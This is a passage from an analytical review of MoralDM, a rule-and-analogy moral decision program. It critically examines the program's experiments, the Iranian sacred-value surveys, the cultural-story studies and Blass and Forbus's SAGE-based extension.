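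Most of the test dilemmas could not show whether the coarse comparison improved MoralDM's decisions. Blass and Forbus, who later extended MoralDM, tested their version only on problems from Waldmann and Dieterich because, they explain, the correct answer to the project's other dilemmas was always to do nothing, so a system could perform well by chance. A program that always chose inaction would have got all of those dilemmas right without using sacred values or k. It would also have ignored the many participants who disagreed with the majority. In the convoy dilemma, Dehghani and colleagues report that 63 per cent of the original participants would not divert the trucks, which leaves more than a third who would.

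Blass and Forbus stopped using the order-of-magnitude comparison to test whether an analogy holds. Instead, they used a more general check that rejects an analogy if it implies something already known to be false of the new case. Some of the original coarseness survived in the solved cases they gave the program. In their English translation of the restaurant case, throwing the bomb does not affect "significantly more people than the alternatives", although it would save nine people and kill one.

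### The same dilemmas in Iran

Dehghani wanted MoralDM to model differences between cultures, and proposed three ways to adapt it. A modeller could change the list of sacred values, supply stories from the culture, or add rules. To investigate adding rules, Dehghani gave four of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas to 270 people in Iran, who were either students at the University of Tehran or in their last year of school, preparing for university. The dilemmas were the convoy, the fish threatened by a dam, the logging company and the two factories.

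Dehghani identified sacred values using Ritov and Baron's method, and reported the choices of those who held them:

| Dilemma | Held the value sacred | Of these, chose to act |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy | 67% | 79% |
| Fish | 42% | 81% |
| Forest | 29% | 11% |
| Factory jobs | 23% | 15% |

People who held forests or jobs sacred mostly preferred inaction, as Ritov and Baron would have predicted, but those who held human life or fish species sacred mostly chose to act. About 53 per cent of the whole sample (the product of the two figures for the convoy) held life sacred and would still have redirected the trucks.

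Differences in the numbers cannot explain this pattern, because the larger loss is ten times the smaller one in all four dilemmas: 1,000 people against 100, 20 species against two, 1,000 square miles against 100, and 500 jobs against 50. MoralDM's formula for k uses only the ratio, so its coarse comparison treats the four dilemmas identically. Lowering k for Iranian participants would make the program redirect the convoy, but also make it trade away the forest and the jobs.

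The reasons participants gave suggested another explanation. Many of those with sacred values in the convoy and fish dilemmas told Dehghani that sacrificing a smaller group to save a larger one was justified. Dehghani connected this with the importance of sacrifice in Iranian culture and, in the dissertation, proposed a new kind of decision called sacrificial-deontological. Someone making this kind of decision holds the value sacred but gives up part of it to preserve the rest, whereas a utilitarian maximises the total without holding the value sacred.

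Dehghani describes the sacrifice as one that saves a larger group of living things. That description fits the dilemmas about people and fish, but an old forest is also a large group of living things, and most people who held forests sacred would not make the sacrifice to save one. The factory workers are alive too, although they stand to lose only their jobs. The explanation therefore needs another reason why sacrifice is appropriate in only two of the dilemmas.

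It is also unclear what the survey measured. Under Ritov and Baron's method, people counted as holding life sacred if they called causing deaths unacceptable however great the benefits. Yet about four in five of them were willing to cause 100 deaths for a large enough benefit. They may have considered the deaths wrong but still the lesser evil. Or the general question and the specific dilemma may have drawn their attention to different things, as Bartels and Medin's work on question formats would suggest. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, and only the first fits Dehghani's account well.

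### The sacrificial rule

Dehghani's new rule selects an option if it involves a sacred value and a sacrifice, and the culture considers that kind of sacrifice moral. A separate line in the knowledge base states that sacrificing people can be moral. Dehghani defines a sacrifice in another rule, whose central condition is `highestUtilChoice`. An option counts as a sacrifice if it has the highest utility and affects the relevant kind of group, whether or not anyone gives something up.

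With this addition, MoralDM matched the Iranian participants on all four dilemmas, by which Dehghani appears to mean that it gave the majority's answer in each. In the forest, fish and factory dilemmas, most participants did not hold the value sacred, and Dehghani writes that they reasoned by costs and benefits. In the convoy dilemma, most did hold it sacred, and the new rule supplies the answer. On this reading, the expected response to every dilemma is the option with the highest utility, so a program that only added up lives, species, square miles and jobs would also have matched the participants on all four.

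If Dehghani instead meant to match only the participants with sacred values, the program would need to act in the cases involving people and fish but not in those involving forests and workers. A modeller could do this by listing people and fish as things that may be sacrificed, but that would use one entry per result to reproduce four results, and the printed version lists only people.

The faulty worked example makes the new rule look even less necessary. As written, its utilities of 900 and −900 are distant, so the original program should have redirected the convoy, matching the Iranians' answer without the new rule. Its answer would then have differed from those MoralDM was built to reproduce.

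Dehghani presents the addition as evidence that MoralDM is flexible, and the claim has some merit. A modeller could add the rule without changing the rest of the program, and anyone can read the rule and see how it represents the culture. The participants' explanations also gave Dehghani a reason to add it beyond the failure of the old rules. Asking people why they decided as they did is a sensible way to start finding rules for a model of their culture.

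But the same four dilemmas both prompted the rule and tested it, so the perfect match shows only that a modeller can write a rule to fit them, which is possible in almost any rule-based system. Dehghani compared the new answers with results that Ritov and Baron had published ten years earlier, so differences in translation, age or education could explain some of the contrast between cultures. Sacrifice in Iranian culture would be a more convincing explanation if an American group had answered the same questionnaire at the same time.

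The survey also gives little reason to treat the choices as different from utilitarian ones. Conway and colleagues (2024) warn that researchers may call a decision utilitarian because it agrees with that philosophy, even though the psychological process behind it may be very different. Dehghani's distinction between utilitarian and sacrificial choices is therefore reasonable. But a utilitarian would also say "it is right to lose a few to save many", so the participants' explanations do not separate the two. Tetlock's idea of a tragic trade-off, in which people weigh one sacred thing against another and may regret the loss whichever they choose, could also explain some of the choices. It would account for the convoy and fish results without a special Iranian rule, but not for the refusals over forests and jobs.

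A better test would use new dilemmas in which the sacrificial and utilitarian accounts make different predictions. In the convoy dilemma, the decision maker gives up other people's lives and risks nothing, whereas the sacrifice a culture celebrates is often self-sacrifice. Dehghani's appendix contains a rule for recognising when someone sacrifices their own life, but the convoy rule does not use it. One version of a dilemma could ask participants to risk themselves and another could ask them to risk a stranger, with the same number of lives at stake. A utilitarian would treat the two versions alike, but someone who valued sacrifice might agree to risk themselves and refuse to risk the stranger. The new rule could not reproduce that difference because it selects whichever option has the highest total.

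## Deciding by analogy with solved dilemmas

MoralDM can also decide a dilemma without its rules about sacred values. A second module compares the new dilemma with every one the program has already solved and copies the decision from the most similar ones, so the program can decide cases for which nobody has written a rule. Dehghani and colleagues needed a measure of similarity that didn't depend on details such as whether a dilemma involved food trucks or factory jobs, and they took one from a psychological theory of analogy.

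### Aligning two situations

In 1983, the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed structure mapping, a theory that people compare two situations mainly by the relations between the things in them, and less by the things themselves. Dehghani and colleagues mention an example from the Cold War. US policymakers considering intervention in Vietnam compared it with the intervention in Korea, which had brought China into the war against the United States, and worried that China would respond with force again. The comparison depended on the relation between intervention and China's response, not on any similarity of climate or terrain. A conjecture carried over from one situation to another in this way is called a candidate inference, and the person or program that draws it still has to check it against whatever else is known.

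MoralDM draws its analogies with the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), a program that Brian Falkenhainer, Kenneth Forbus and Gentner published in 1989. SME takes two cases written as formal statements, a familiar one called the base and a new one called the target, and works in four steps:

1. It pairs statements in the two cases that use the same relation, and pairs the things those statements relate.
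2. It assembles these pairs into consistent mappings. Each item in one case may correspond to only one item in the other, and if two statements correspond, so must the things they relate, in the same order.
3. It scores each mapping. Every pair starts with a score, and a pair of relations passes some of its score down to the things it relates. Two events that belong to a shared chain of causes therefore collect more than two events that merely resemble each other.
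4. It looks for statements in the base that have no counterpart in the target but are connected to something that does. It rewrites these in the target's terms, as candidate inferences.

Because of the third step, SME ranks mappings with deep shared structure, such as one cause leading to another, above mappings with many isolated similarities. Gentner calls this preference systematicity.

### From the factories to the convoy

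One published analogy has the two-factory dilemma as its base and the convoy dilemma as its target. In the factory dilemma, moving financial support from one factory to the other would eliminate 50 jobs and save 500, and MoralDM has already decided to leave the money where it is. Dehghani reports that SME pairs inaction in the first dilemma with inaction in the second, and the encodings in the dissertation's appendix show how it can do so.

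The factory encoding contains this statement, again with simplified labels:

```
(causes-PropSit (chosenItem selecting transfer) save)
```

The convoy encoding contains two of the same form:

```
(causes-PropSit (chosenItem selecting order) save)
(causes-PropSit (chosenItem selecting inaction) die-1000)
```

Taken alone, the factory statement could pair with either of these. If it paired with the second, transferring the money would correspond to leaving the trucks alone, and the stored decision not to transfer would turn into advice to divert the convoy. But that pairing conflicts with most of what the two cases share:

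| Factories (solved) | Convoy (new) |
|---|---|
| Choosing the transfer leads to a rescue | Choosing the order leads to a rescue |
| You rescue people by means of the transfer | You rescue people by means of the order |
| The rescue benefits 500 workers | The rescue benefits 1,000 people |
| The transfer puts 50 workers out of work | The order kills 100 people |
| Inaction means not making the transfer | Inaction means not giving the order |
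| The decision is inaction | No counterpart |

The first five rows support one another, so SME can build a larger mapping by pairing the transfer with the order. The last row then gives the candidate inference that the decision about the convoy is inaction.

The solved case also records that MoralDM chose inaction because both options involve a sacred value and the outcomes are not an order of magnitude apart. SME can transfer this justification to a new dilemma along with the decision. A dilemma solved by analogy can therefore enter the library with a justification taken from an earlier case, and later serve as a precedent itself.

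SME gave the two cases a normalised similarity of 0.474. In the version of MoralDM that Blass and Forbus built later, a case matched with itself would score 1. By that standard the convoy's closest analogue is not very close, and an incidental difference in encoding may be part of the reason. EA NLU, the program that translated the stories, encoded the 1,000 deaths as an event but the 500 lost jobs as a state of affairs, so the encodings link inaction to its consequences with different relations, `causes-PropSit` for the convoy and `causes-PropProp` for the factories. SME normally pairs only identical relations, although it can relax this requirement. The similarity that a reader notices first, that more people suffer if nobody acts, may therefore have added little to the score.

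The analogy is also weak as a moral argument because it applies a decision about jobs to a choice about deaths. Someone might reasonably refuse to shift a subsidy from 50 workers to 500, because a government should keep its commitments, and still think that 1,000 lives outweigh such a commitment. In SME, the difference between losing a job and dying slightly lowers the similarity score, but it cannot count as a reason for a different answer.

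Dehghani's survey in Iran suggests that people treat the convoy and factory dilemmas differently. Most of those who held life sacred would redirect the convoy, but most of those who held jobs sacred would not move money between the factories. Suppose MoralDM learned the convoy answer from the first group and was then given the factory dilemma. If the similarity were high enough in that direction too, the program would use the analogy to recommend the transfer, which most of the second group refused.

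Two of the 2008 papers pair the convoy problem with a closer dilemma about traffic-safety funds (50 lives against 200). Dehghani and colleagues solve the convoy problem by analogy with the traffic problem, and the companion paper does the reverse. Both problems concern lives, so the objection about jobs does not apply. But if each problem serves as the precedent for the other, MoralDM's rules or a person must solve one of them first.

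### Filters and votes

SME can find some mapping between almost any two dilemmas, so the 2008 version of MoralDM filters analogies in two ways. The similarity score must exceed a threshold, and the coarse comparison of outcomes must give the same result in both cases, so that a precedent whose outcomes are close cannot decide a dilemma whose outcomes are far apart. Dehghani and colleagues argue that a different result probably calls for a different kind of reasoning.

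The second filter probably rejected very little, because all the test dilemmas involved sacred values. If MoralDM compared outcomes as its printed rules suggest, a sacred value always makes them close, whatever the numbers. The filter would then only confirm that MoralDM had recognised a sacred value in both cases.

Dehghani's dissertation adds a third filter, which checks the agent's intention. If the intention behind the decision in the base has moral value, the intention behind the copied decision must have it too. The program also checks that the intended outcome is achievable and that the choice does not hurt a Muslim, a condition evidently written for Iranian stories. The convoy and the factories pass because neither encoding gives the agent a special intention.

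Every precedent that passes the filters gets one vote, and MoralDM chooses the option with the most votes. It uses average similarity only to break ties. Two precedents that barely clear the threshold can therefore outvote one that matches the new case almost perfectly. A casuist would find this odd, since a near-identical case is usually the best guide. Voting does offer some protection against a single misleading match, unless the precedents all share the same fault.

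### When the rules and the precedents disagree

The two modules work in parallel. If they agree, MoralDM gives their shared answer, and if only one reaches an answer, MoralDM uses that. If neither does, it makes no decision. When the answers conflict, the 2008 version always uses the one from the rules. The version in the 2009 dissertation uses the answer from analogy if the new dilemma closely resembles its closest precedent, and otherwise uses the one from the rules. Dehghani does not specify how close the resemblance must be.

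Under the 2008 procedure, precedents could fill gaps in the rules but not override them, so a program that had learned fifty cases in which people accepted a sacrifice would still follow a rule against it. The 2009 procedure lets a close precedent override a rule. This suits Dehghani's aim of modelling a culture by giving the program that culture's stories, but it also lets a bad precedent override a good rule.

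### The three experiments

In each experiment, a decision was correct if it matched what MoralDM's designers understood to be the majority's answer. The first experiment used eight scenarios, four from Ritov and Baron and four from Waldmann and Dieterich. The library started empty, and MoralDM added each scenario after deciding it correctly. The second experiment used the 12 scenarios from Ritov and Baron's first experiment, which cover subjects such as civil rights, nature reserves, Jewish settlements and Arab villages.

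| Correct decisions | Experiment 1 (8 scenarios) | Experiment 2 (12 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| MoralDM as a whole | 8 | 11 |
| Rules alone | 8 | 8 |
| Analogy alone | 5 | 11 |

In the first experiment, analogy failed on the opening scenario because there were no stored cases to compare it with. It failed on two others, including one in which destroying a torpedo aimed at six soldiers would kill three other people, because their causal structure differed from that of the stored cases. Dehghani and colleagues write that the program found no appropriate analogue for these two scenarios, while Dehghani writes that bad mappings led to incorrect decisions. The difference matters because a wrong answer from analogy would test how MoralDM settles conflicts between analogy and the rules, but a missing answer would not. The second experiment did not test this either, because in each scenario both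 modules were right, the rules gave no answer, or, in one case, both failed.

Dehghani and colleagues say that people chose the option with the lower total utility in all eight scenarios. That cannot be true of the four from Waldmann and Dieterich because, according to the companion paper, MoralDM had to choose between two interventions with identical results, such as throwing the bomb and throwing the guest.

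The best case for analogy is a scenario about Israeli settlements in the second experiment. The rules could not solve it because MoralDM lacked the information that Israelis may regard Israeli land as sacred. Analogy supplied the expected answer from other scenarios, including one in which the sacred value was the protection of a nature reserve. MoralDM's list of sacred values contains an entry that pairs an army with operating in a nature reserve, which seems to have been written for that one scenario. A similar entry for land might have let the rules solve the settlement case, but analogy made it unnecessary. This is an advantage because nobody can list every value in advance.

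But to learn from the nature reserve that the land in the settlement case is sacred, a program would also have to learn who holds it sacred, and the analogy does not show this. Land may be sacred to one Israeli and not to another, and Palestinians may hold the same land sacred for different reasons.

The published design does not quite explain this success either. If the program did not recognise a sacred value, its rules should have treated the case as an ordinary calculation and chosen the option with the higher utility. The rules would then have given a wrong answer instead of none, and in 2008 that answer would have overruled the analogy. The outcomes should also have counted as distant, so the second filter should have rejected the nature reserve as a precedent. Dehghani attributes the failures of the rules to scenarios with unusual structure or content. Perhaps the rules could not calculate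 the utilities, and so produced neither a decision nor a comparison for the filter to check.

The episode suggests a good reason for the 2009 procedure. If someone forgets to list a sacred value, the rules may yield a confident recommendation to trade it away. A close precedent can prevent this only if it can override the rules.

### Learning from more cases

In the third experiment, Dehghani and colleagues tested whether analogy improves as the library grows. They built every possible library of one to seven cases from the eight solved scenarios in the first experiment, 254 in all. They then ran the analogy module, without the rules, on each scenario missing from each library. This produced 1,016 decisions, including 56 for the one-case libraries and only eight for the seven-case libraries.

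As the library grew, the share of correct answers rose steadily (a correlation of 0.97) and the share of cases with no answer fell (−0.95). Wrong answers rose from 18 to 25 per cent, a change Dehghani and colleagues describe as insignificant. Blass and Forbus note that the module was never more than 75 per cent accurate. With seven precedents, it therefore seems to have answered all eight scenarios, six correctly and two incorrectly.

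The correlations compare library size with seven averages, one for each size. With so few points, even a substantial rise in errors could fail to reach significance, so the result does not show that errors stayed level. A rise would be plausible, because a larger library contains more misleading precedents that might pass the filters. Wrong answers from analogy do little harm when the rules supply a better answer, which takes priority, but they matter more in cases that the rules cannot decide, which are the cases the designers wanted analogy to handle.

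Part of the improvement may come from the make-up of the set, which contained two families of four similar scenarios, one family from each study. The chance that a library contains another member of the test scenario's family is 43 per cent with one case, 71 per cent with two, 89 per cent with three, and 100 per cent with five or more. A program that could only recognise family members would therefore also have improved as its library grew.

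Dehghani concludes more broadly that experience shifts MoralDM from calculating costs and benefits to recognising familiar situations. The experiment did not show this shift. The module ran without the rules, so when it found no precedent, it gave no answer instead of calculating one.

MoralDM also stored only correct decisions in its library, so somebody had to check them against the psychologists' results. This made no difference to the first experiment, in which every decision was correct, but outside an experiment nobody would check. An incorrect decision could then enter the library and count as a vote in later cases, possibly leading to similar errors.

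In *MoralDM*, Dehghani and colleagues explain that in the second experiment the program attempted each of the 12 scenarios with the other 11 in its library as solved cases. The rules could solve only eight of the 12, so every library contained three or four decisions that the rules could not have produced. Dehghani and colleagues do not explain who or what supplied these decisions. According to the dissertation, however, analogy always fails on the first scenario of each experiment for lack of precedents. This does not fit the dissertation's results for the second experiment, where analogy failed only once, on a scenario with an unusual causal structure.

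### A program that always does nothing

Dehghani and colleagues report that MoralDM's eight correct decisions out of eight are statistically significant (p < 0.005). One would get this result by comparing MoralDM with coin flips, which would be right eight times in a row once in 256 attempts. A program that always chooses inaction is a harder baseline to beat. According to Blass and Forbus, inaction was the right answer to every dilemma in the project outside the eight stories they took from Waldmann and Dieterich, and therefore to all those from Ritov and Baron.

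Such a program would have scored 12 out of 12 in the second experiment, one more than MoralDM.

A rule of always choosing inaction would have done worse than MoralDM in the first experiment. It would have got Ritov and Baron's four scenarios right, but it could not have chosen between two interventions in the other four, so it would have scored four out of eight. In those other four, MoralDM's designers followed Waldmann and Dieterich's results and counted moving the threat, rather than the victim, as correct. With a second instruction to move the threat when inaction is unavailable, the rule would have got all eight right.

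| | Experiment 1 (of 8) | Experiment 2 (of 12) | Different scenarios (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoralDM | 8 | 11 | 15 |
| Always inaction | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Inaction if available, otherwise move the threat | 8 | 12 | 16 |

Blass and Forbus describe the eight scenarios from 2008 differently. They say these are the same eight they used themselves, in which each story about moving a threat is paired with one about moving a victim. If they are right, the correct answer was to act in four scenarios and not to act in the other four, so a program that always chose inaction would have got four of the eight right.

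The comparison is slightly unfair, because anyone can write a two-line rule after seeing which decisions count as correct. But MoralDM's designers had seen them too, and the short rule shows how little was needed to decide the scenarios correctly.

The same fact changes what we can conclude from the analogy module's 11 correct answers in the second experiment. If the right decision was always inaction, every precedent in the library recommended inaction. The module could then answer correctly using any precedent that passed the filters, as long as it matched inaction in the precedent to inaction in the new dilemma. Its answers are some evidence that SME aligns dilemmas sensibly, but not that MoralDM can tell a good precedent from a bad one.

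A related concern is that Dehghani set the similarity threshold using some of the scenarios later used to test the program. Dehghani picked four scenarios at random from the test set, tried six thresholds from 0.35 to 0.6, and kept 0.45, where analogy performed best. With four scenarios, a single changed answer moves the score by 25 percentage points, so the best threshold could easily have been different. The next threshold up, 0.5, would have rejected the convoy's closest analogue, which scored 0.474. Dehghani did keep the threshold fixed afterwards, and choosing among six values leaves limited room for tailoring. Still, setting the threshold on four scenarios that were kept out of the later tests would have removed the doubt.

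Unlike a program that always gives the same answer, MoralDM still has rules that give different answers depending on whether a value is on its list. This is in line with the correlation reported in *Protected values and omission bias*. Matching the majority on each scenario did not test MoralDM's ability to vary its answers in this way.

Dilemmas in which people with sacred values prefer to act, such as those Tanner and Medin published in 2004, would also have helped. Tanner and Medin also found that describing outcomes as gains or as losses made no difference to people with strong protected values but did influence people with few. A model of sacred values ought to reproduce that contrast, which a model that always gives the same answer cannot do.

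### The case for using both

Dehghani and colleagues combined rules with analogy because moral dilemmas are too varied for any set of rules to cover, and because they thought it psychologically implausible to write a special rule for each awkward case. Analogy needs solved cases to start from, and the rules provide the first ones. In 1982, before large knowledge bases were available, Patrick Winston had already described a program that reasoned from both rules and past cases.

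Dehghani also gives a psychological reason for using both rules and precedents. The psychologist Elke Weber distinguishes decisions made by calculation, by feeling and by recognition. In recognition, a person sees that a situation is of a familiar kind and responds accordingly. This may work through a rule, a remembered case or a social role. A program with both rules and precedents can represent more of this variety than one that only maximises utility.

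The experiments support combining rules with analogy less clearly than the program's designers suggest. In the first experiment, the rules alone did as well as the combination, and in the second, analogy alone did. The combination beats both methods only when the two sets of scenarios are pooled. According to the results in *MoralDM*, the rules were right on 12 of the 16 different scenarios, analogy on 14 and the combination on 15, a slight advantage over analogy alone. Always choosing inaction would also have been right on 12.

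A program that must learn by itself needs rules to get started, but people rarely learn by themselves. Children hear stories in which somebody has already marked the right choice, and a modeller can likewise give a program solved cases. The program would then depend less on rules and more on the quality of its analogies.

Measuring that quality requires a library with precedents that look similar to the new dilemma but have a different answer. The two restaurant stories are good examples because each is the other's closest surface match, yet people tend to judge them differently. A program that copies the answer from the most similar-looking case will get both wrong.

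## Learning from stories and from groups of cases

The solved dilemmas in MoralDM's library came from psychology experiments, whereas people learn right from wrong partly through the stories they grow up with, in which someone faces a hard choice and makes it well. Dehghani investigated whether people use such stories as analogues when they judge an unfamiliar dilemma, much as MoralDM uses its precedents.

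Psychologists disagree about how much stories teach. In 1999 Darcia Narvaez and colleagues had schoolchildren and university students read moral stories and pick the most similar story from several alternatives. At every age, the most popular choice had the same actions as the original but a different theme, and younger children chose the story with the matching theme less often. Narvaez later argued that if children miss the themes of moral stories, the stories cannot be teaching them morality. Dehghani replies that children generally notice surface features before relations, so a story they hear often may teach its lesson years after the first telling.

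### Four versions of a wrestler's choice

To find stories that most Iranians know, Dehghani asked 199 of them to list the cultural and moral stories that came to mind. The stories they named most often, apart from religious and political ones, all praised sacrifice. In one, the champion wrestler Pourya Vali loses on purpose because his opponent's mother hopes the prize money will buy her son a house.

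For *The Role of Cultural Narratives in Moral Decision Making*, Dehghani, Sachdeva and colleagues (2009) wrote four variants of this tale about an athlete called Ali. The participants were 364 students and school leavers in Iran and 48 undergraduates at Northwestern, whose versions had American names and sports. Each participant read one variant, and none saw the original. They first said whether the athlete should win the match or lose it to make the mother happy. They then named any story the text reminded them of and listed similarities and differences.

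| What changes | The situation | Iranians who recalled the tale | Iranians who chose to lose | Americans who chose to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Ali is a table-tennis champion, and the opponent needs the prize to get married | 66% | 83% | 7% |
| Structure | Ali is a champion wrestler, and the prize would buy the mother expensive clothes | 56% | 65% | 0% |
| Surface and structure | Ali is a table-tennis champion, and the prize would buy the mother expensive clothes | 51% | 82% | 0% |
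| Sacred value | Ali is the challenger, and the champion's mother prays that her son will keep his status | 43% | 68% | 0% |

If people reason by analogy with the tale, replacing wrestling with table tennis should make little difference, but replacing a house with expensive clothes should weaken the case for sacrifice. The first two rows fit this prediction, but the third does not, because 82 per cent chose to lose even though the mother wanted clothes. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that this variant reminded people of other stories that praise sacrifice, including one about a running match. Among those who chose to lose, 31 per cent named a different story, compared with 12 per cent in the surface variant. This explanation may be right, but Dehghani and colleagues had not predicted the effect.

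Iranians may instead simply admire sacrifice and need no particular story to choose it. Dehghani addresses this possibility with the participants' lists of similarities and differences. Of the Iranians who reported structural similarities to the tale, 92 per cent chose to lose, whereas 71 per cent of those who reported structural differences chose to win. But participants wrote these lists after choosing, so they may have looked for reasons to support their choice. Blass and Forbus cite evidence that people often justify moral judgements only after making them.

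Dehghani's figures for recall suggest that remembering the tale had little effect. In the surface variant, 55 per cent of participants recalled it and chose to lose, while 11 per cent recalled it and chose to win, so 83 per cent of those who recalled it chose to lose. The figure for the whole group was also 83 per cent, so those who did not recall the tale must have chosen to lose about as often. The same calculation gives nearly equal shares for the two groups in the next two variants. Recall went with more sacrifice only when Ali was the challenger, at roughly 77 per cent against 61. The tale could still have influenced people who did not name it, but the experiment cannot distinguish that influence from a general admiration for sacrifice.

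The American results are inconclusive. Almost all of the Americans chose to win (the 7 per cent who chose to lose were probably one person), so a change in structure could hardly have lowered that number. Dehghani and colleagues speculate that Americans may treat the rules of the game as a sacred value.

### A boy soldier and a farmer

The same participants judged variants of two more stories. In one, Hossein Fahmideh, a boy who sneaked into the army during the Iran–Iraq war, sacrifices his life to stop a column of tanks. In the other, a farmer named Dehghan Fadakar finds a railway line blocked by a landslide, sets fire to his coat and stands on the track to warn an approaching train. Iranian children read the farmer's story in their third-grade schoolbook.

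| Share choosing sacrifice | Surface changed | Structure changed | Both changed | Sacred value changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy soldier, Iranians | 50% | 32% | 45% | 30% |
| Boy soldier, Americans | 33% | 17% | 25% | 22% |
| Farmer, Iranians | 83% | 56% | 47% | Not tested |
| Farmer, Americans | 46% | 37% | 48% | Not tested |

In the soldier's story, the structural change gives the boy a better alternative. If he warns his commander, other units will strike the enemy, so he does not need to die. People can see why this matters without knowing the story, and the American percentages fall in much the same way as the Iranian ones. With about 12 Americans per variant, the differences among the American percentages were not statistically significant, but they give little support to the idea that only people who know the story respond to the change.

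The farmer's story is better evidence for analogy. Iranians chose the risk much less often when the structure changed, while the Americans' answers followed no clear pattern. In laboratory studies of memory, surface similarity mostly determines which story comes to mind, and shared structure determines what people infer from it. Recall also fit this pattern. The variant that changed the structure but kept the farmer, the lamp and the landslide reminded 98 per cent of Iranians of the original, compared with 88 per cent for the variant that changed the surface details to a man with a flashlight and a collapsed bridge.

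### Simulating the answers

Dehghani then gave MoralDM the three original stories as solved cases and tested it on the variants. Each solved case included the hero's decision, his intention and the moral value of that intention. Every variant was similar enough to its original to pass the similarity threshold, so the outcome depended on whether MoralDM found that the two intentions had the same moral value. Losing so that a young man can marry has the same moral value as losing so that he can buy a house, so MoralDM copied the sacrifice in the surface variant. When the prize would buy expensive clothes, the values no longer matched, so MoralDM rejected the analogy. Its rules then chose the option that most benefited the athlete, which was to win.

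Dehghani reports that MoralDM matched the Iranian results because it distinguished between the variants. It reproduced the direction of the difference, since Iranians chose sacrifice less often when the mother wanted clothes. But 65 per cent of them still chose it in that variant, so MoralDM got the variant wrong by the majority standard of its earlier tests.

According to Dehghani, MoralDM rejects the analogy whenever the structure or the sacred value changes. If so, it would have disagreed with the Iranian majority on three of the four wrestling variants. Across all 11 variants of the three stories, it would have agreed with the majority on six and disagreed on four, with one even split, which is the same score as a program that always chose sacrifice.

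MoralDM also measured utility differently for these stories. For the convoy, it counted everyone who would live or die, but here it counted only the benefit to the hero. If it had counted the passengers on the train, its rules might have favored the farmer taking the risk even without a story to compare. To simulate the Americans, Dehghani removed the three stories from the knowledge base, and MoralDM then chose the hero's own benefit every time. This matches the American majority on every variant, but nearly half of the Americans thought the farmer should risk his life, so people can reach that judgment without knowing an Iranian story.

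### Retrieval in two stages

The original MoralDM compared each new dilemma with every stored case, which is easy with eight cases but impractical with as many stories as a person knows. In *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, Blass and Forbus replaced this exhaustive comparison with MAC/FAC, a model of memory retrieval that Forbus, Gentner and Keith Law published in the 1990s.

MAC/FAC starts with a quick comparison that ignores how the parts of a case fit together. It counts how often each concept occurs in each case, multiplies the two counts for every concept that two cases share, and adds the products. For example, a new dilemma about whether to throw the restaurant bomb onto the patio might mention a bomb twice, throwing once and death twice. The dilemma about throwing a guest onto the bomb might have the same counts and score 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. A dilemma about diverting a train might share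 only the two mentions of death and score 4. MAC/FAC passes up to three of the highest-scoring cases to the Structure-Mapping Engine, which aligns each with the new dilemma.

This plausibly explains why people are reminded of stories that look alike, but it creates a problem in moral reasoning, because the misleading dilemma about the guest is the easiest to retrieve. The train dilemma would be a better guide, because its rescuer also moves the threat.

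### Merging cases in SAGE

Blass and Forbus tried to solve this problem with a program called SAGE (Sequential Analogical Generalization Engine), which stores similar cases in merged form. When a new case arrives, SAGE finds the most similar item in its library. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, SAGE merges the two and replaces the things that differ, such as a bomb and a train, with an abstract placeholder. Otherwise it stores the new case separately. For each fact in a merged case, SAGE also records the proportion of the original cases in which that fact was true.

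For example, suppose SAGE starts with the bomb thrown onto the patio, then adds the train diverted from a bus, and then a torpedo diverted from a boat:

| Fact | After the bomb | After the train | After the torpedo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting prevents a greater harm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The harm done is a side effect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The threat is a bomb | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| The people in danger are in a vehicle | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

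SAGE ignores facts below a fixed cutoff when it compares the merged case with a new one. With a cutoff of 0.4, the bomb would still count after two cases but not after three. The shared facts would still count, so a new dilemma could then match well without a bomb.

The last row shows a weakness of this method. A fact can be common without being morally relevant. Two of the three threatened groups happen to be in vehicles, so SAGE would give that fact twice as much weight as the bomb. More varied cases would usually reduce such coincidences, but if SAGE learned about courage from children's stories that all had male heroes, it would treat the hero's sex as part of the pattern.

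The same process might explain why Iranians recalled the tale of Pourya Vali even from variants that barely resembled it on the surface. Dehghani suggests that people who hear many versions of a story remember its general outline and can then recognise it in unfamiliar settings.

### Eight dilemmas designed to be confused

Blass and Forbus tested SAGE on four pairs of dilemmas from Waldmann and Dieterich. In each pair, the correct answer is to act when the rescuer would move the threat, but not when the rescuer would move a victim. Each dilemma therefore has the same answer as three of the other seven and the opposite answer to four, including the nearly identical one it is paired with.

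For each dilemma, they trained the program on every possible subset of the other seven. They compared four methods. Three used MAC/FAC to search merged cases, individual cases or both, and the fourth fully compared the new dilemma with every individual case.

Searching only merged cases was exactly as accurate as the exhaustive comparison. With all seven other dilemmas available, both methods answered all eight dilemmas correctly, as did searching merged and individual cases together. Searching only individual cases was nearly 100 per cent accurate with four stored cases but fell to 75 per cent with seven. Blass and Forbus explain in their supplementary notes that MAC/FAC returns at most three cases at a time, and that the program searches only once more if it rejects them all. The program therefore probably examined every case when only four were stored, but with seven it could use up both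 searches on misleading cases before finding a good one.

Whichever method it used, the program gave either the right answer or none. It first used rules to work out certain facts about each new dilemma, including whether the harm would be a means of preventing the greater harm or a side effect. The justification attached to each solved dilemma contained the same kind of fact. If the program compared the patio dilemma with the one about throwing a guest, the analogy would imply that the death on the patio was a means. The program had already worked out the opposite, so it rejected the analogy and tried the next one. Every misleading case differed from the new dilemma in this way, so the program never accepted one.

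The accuracy figures therefore measure how well each method finds a usable case. Larger libraries do better partly because they are more likely to contain a case of the right kind. The probability is three in seven with one stored case and 97 per cent with four. Merged cases had an advantage only in the larger libraries, and with seven stored cases the difference was two dilemmas out of eight.

Blass and Forbus write that their program followed the principle of double effect without anyone stating it explicitly. This is true in the limited sense that the program had no rule permitting harm as a side effect. But its rules and the justifications in its solved cases already distinguished means from side effects, so it only had to learn which verdict went with each. A harder test would include many irrelevant facts in the justifications and allow the program to make mistakes.

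Blass and Forbus call their results preliminary. All eight dilemmas concern double effect, the representations are simple, and the rules about protected values were ready-made. People learn from far more than seven stories, over many years. Blass and Forbus wanted to try the method on cultural narratives such as Aesop's fables.

### Learning explicit rules from ethicists

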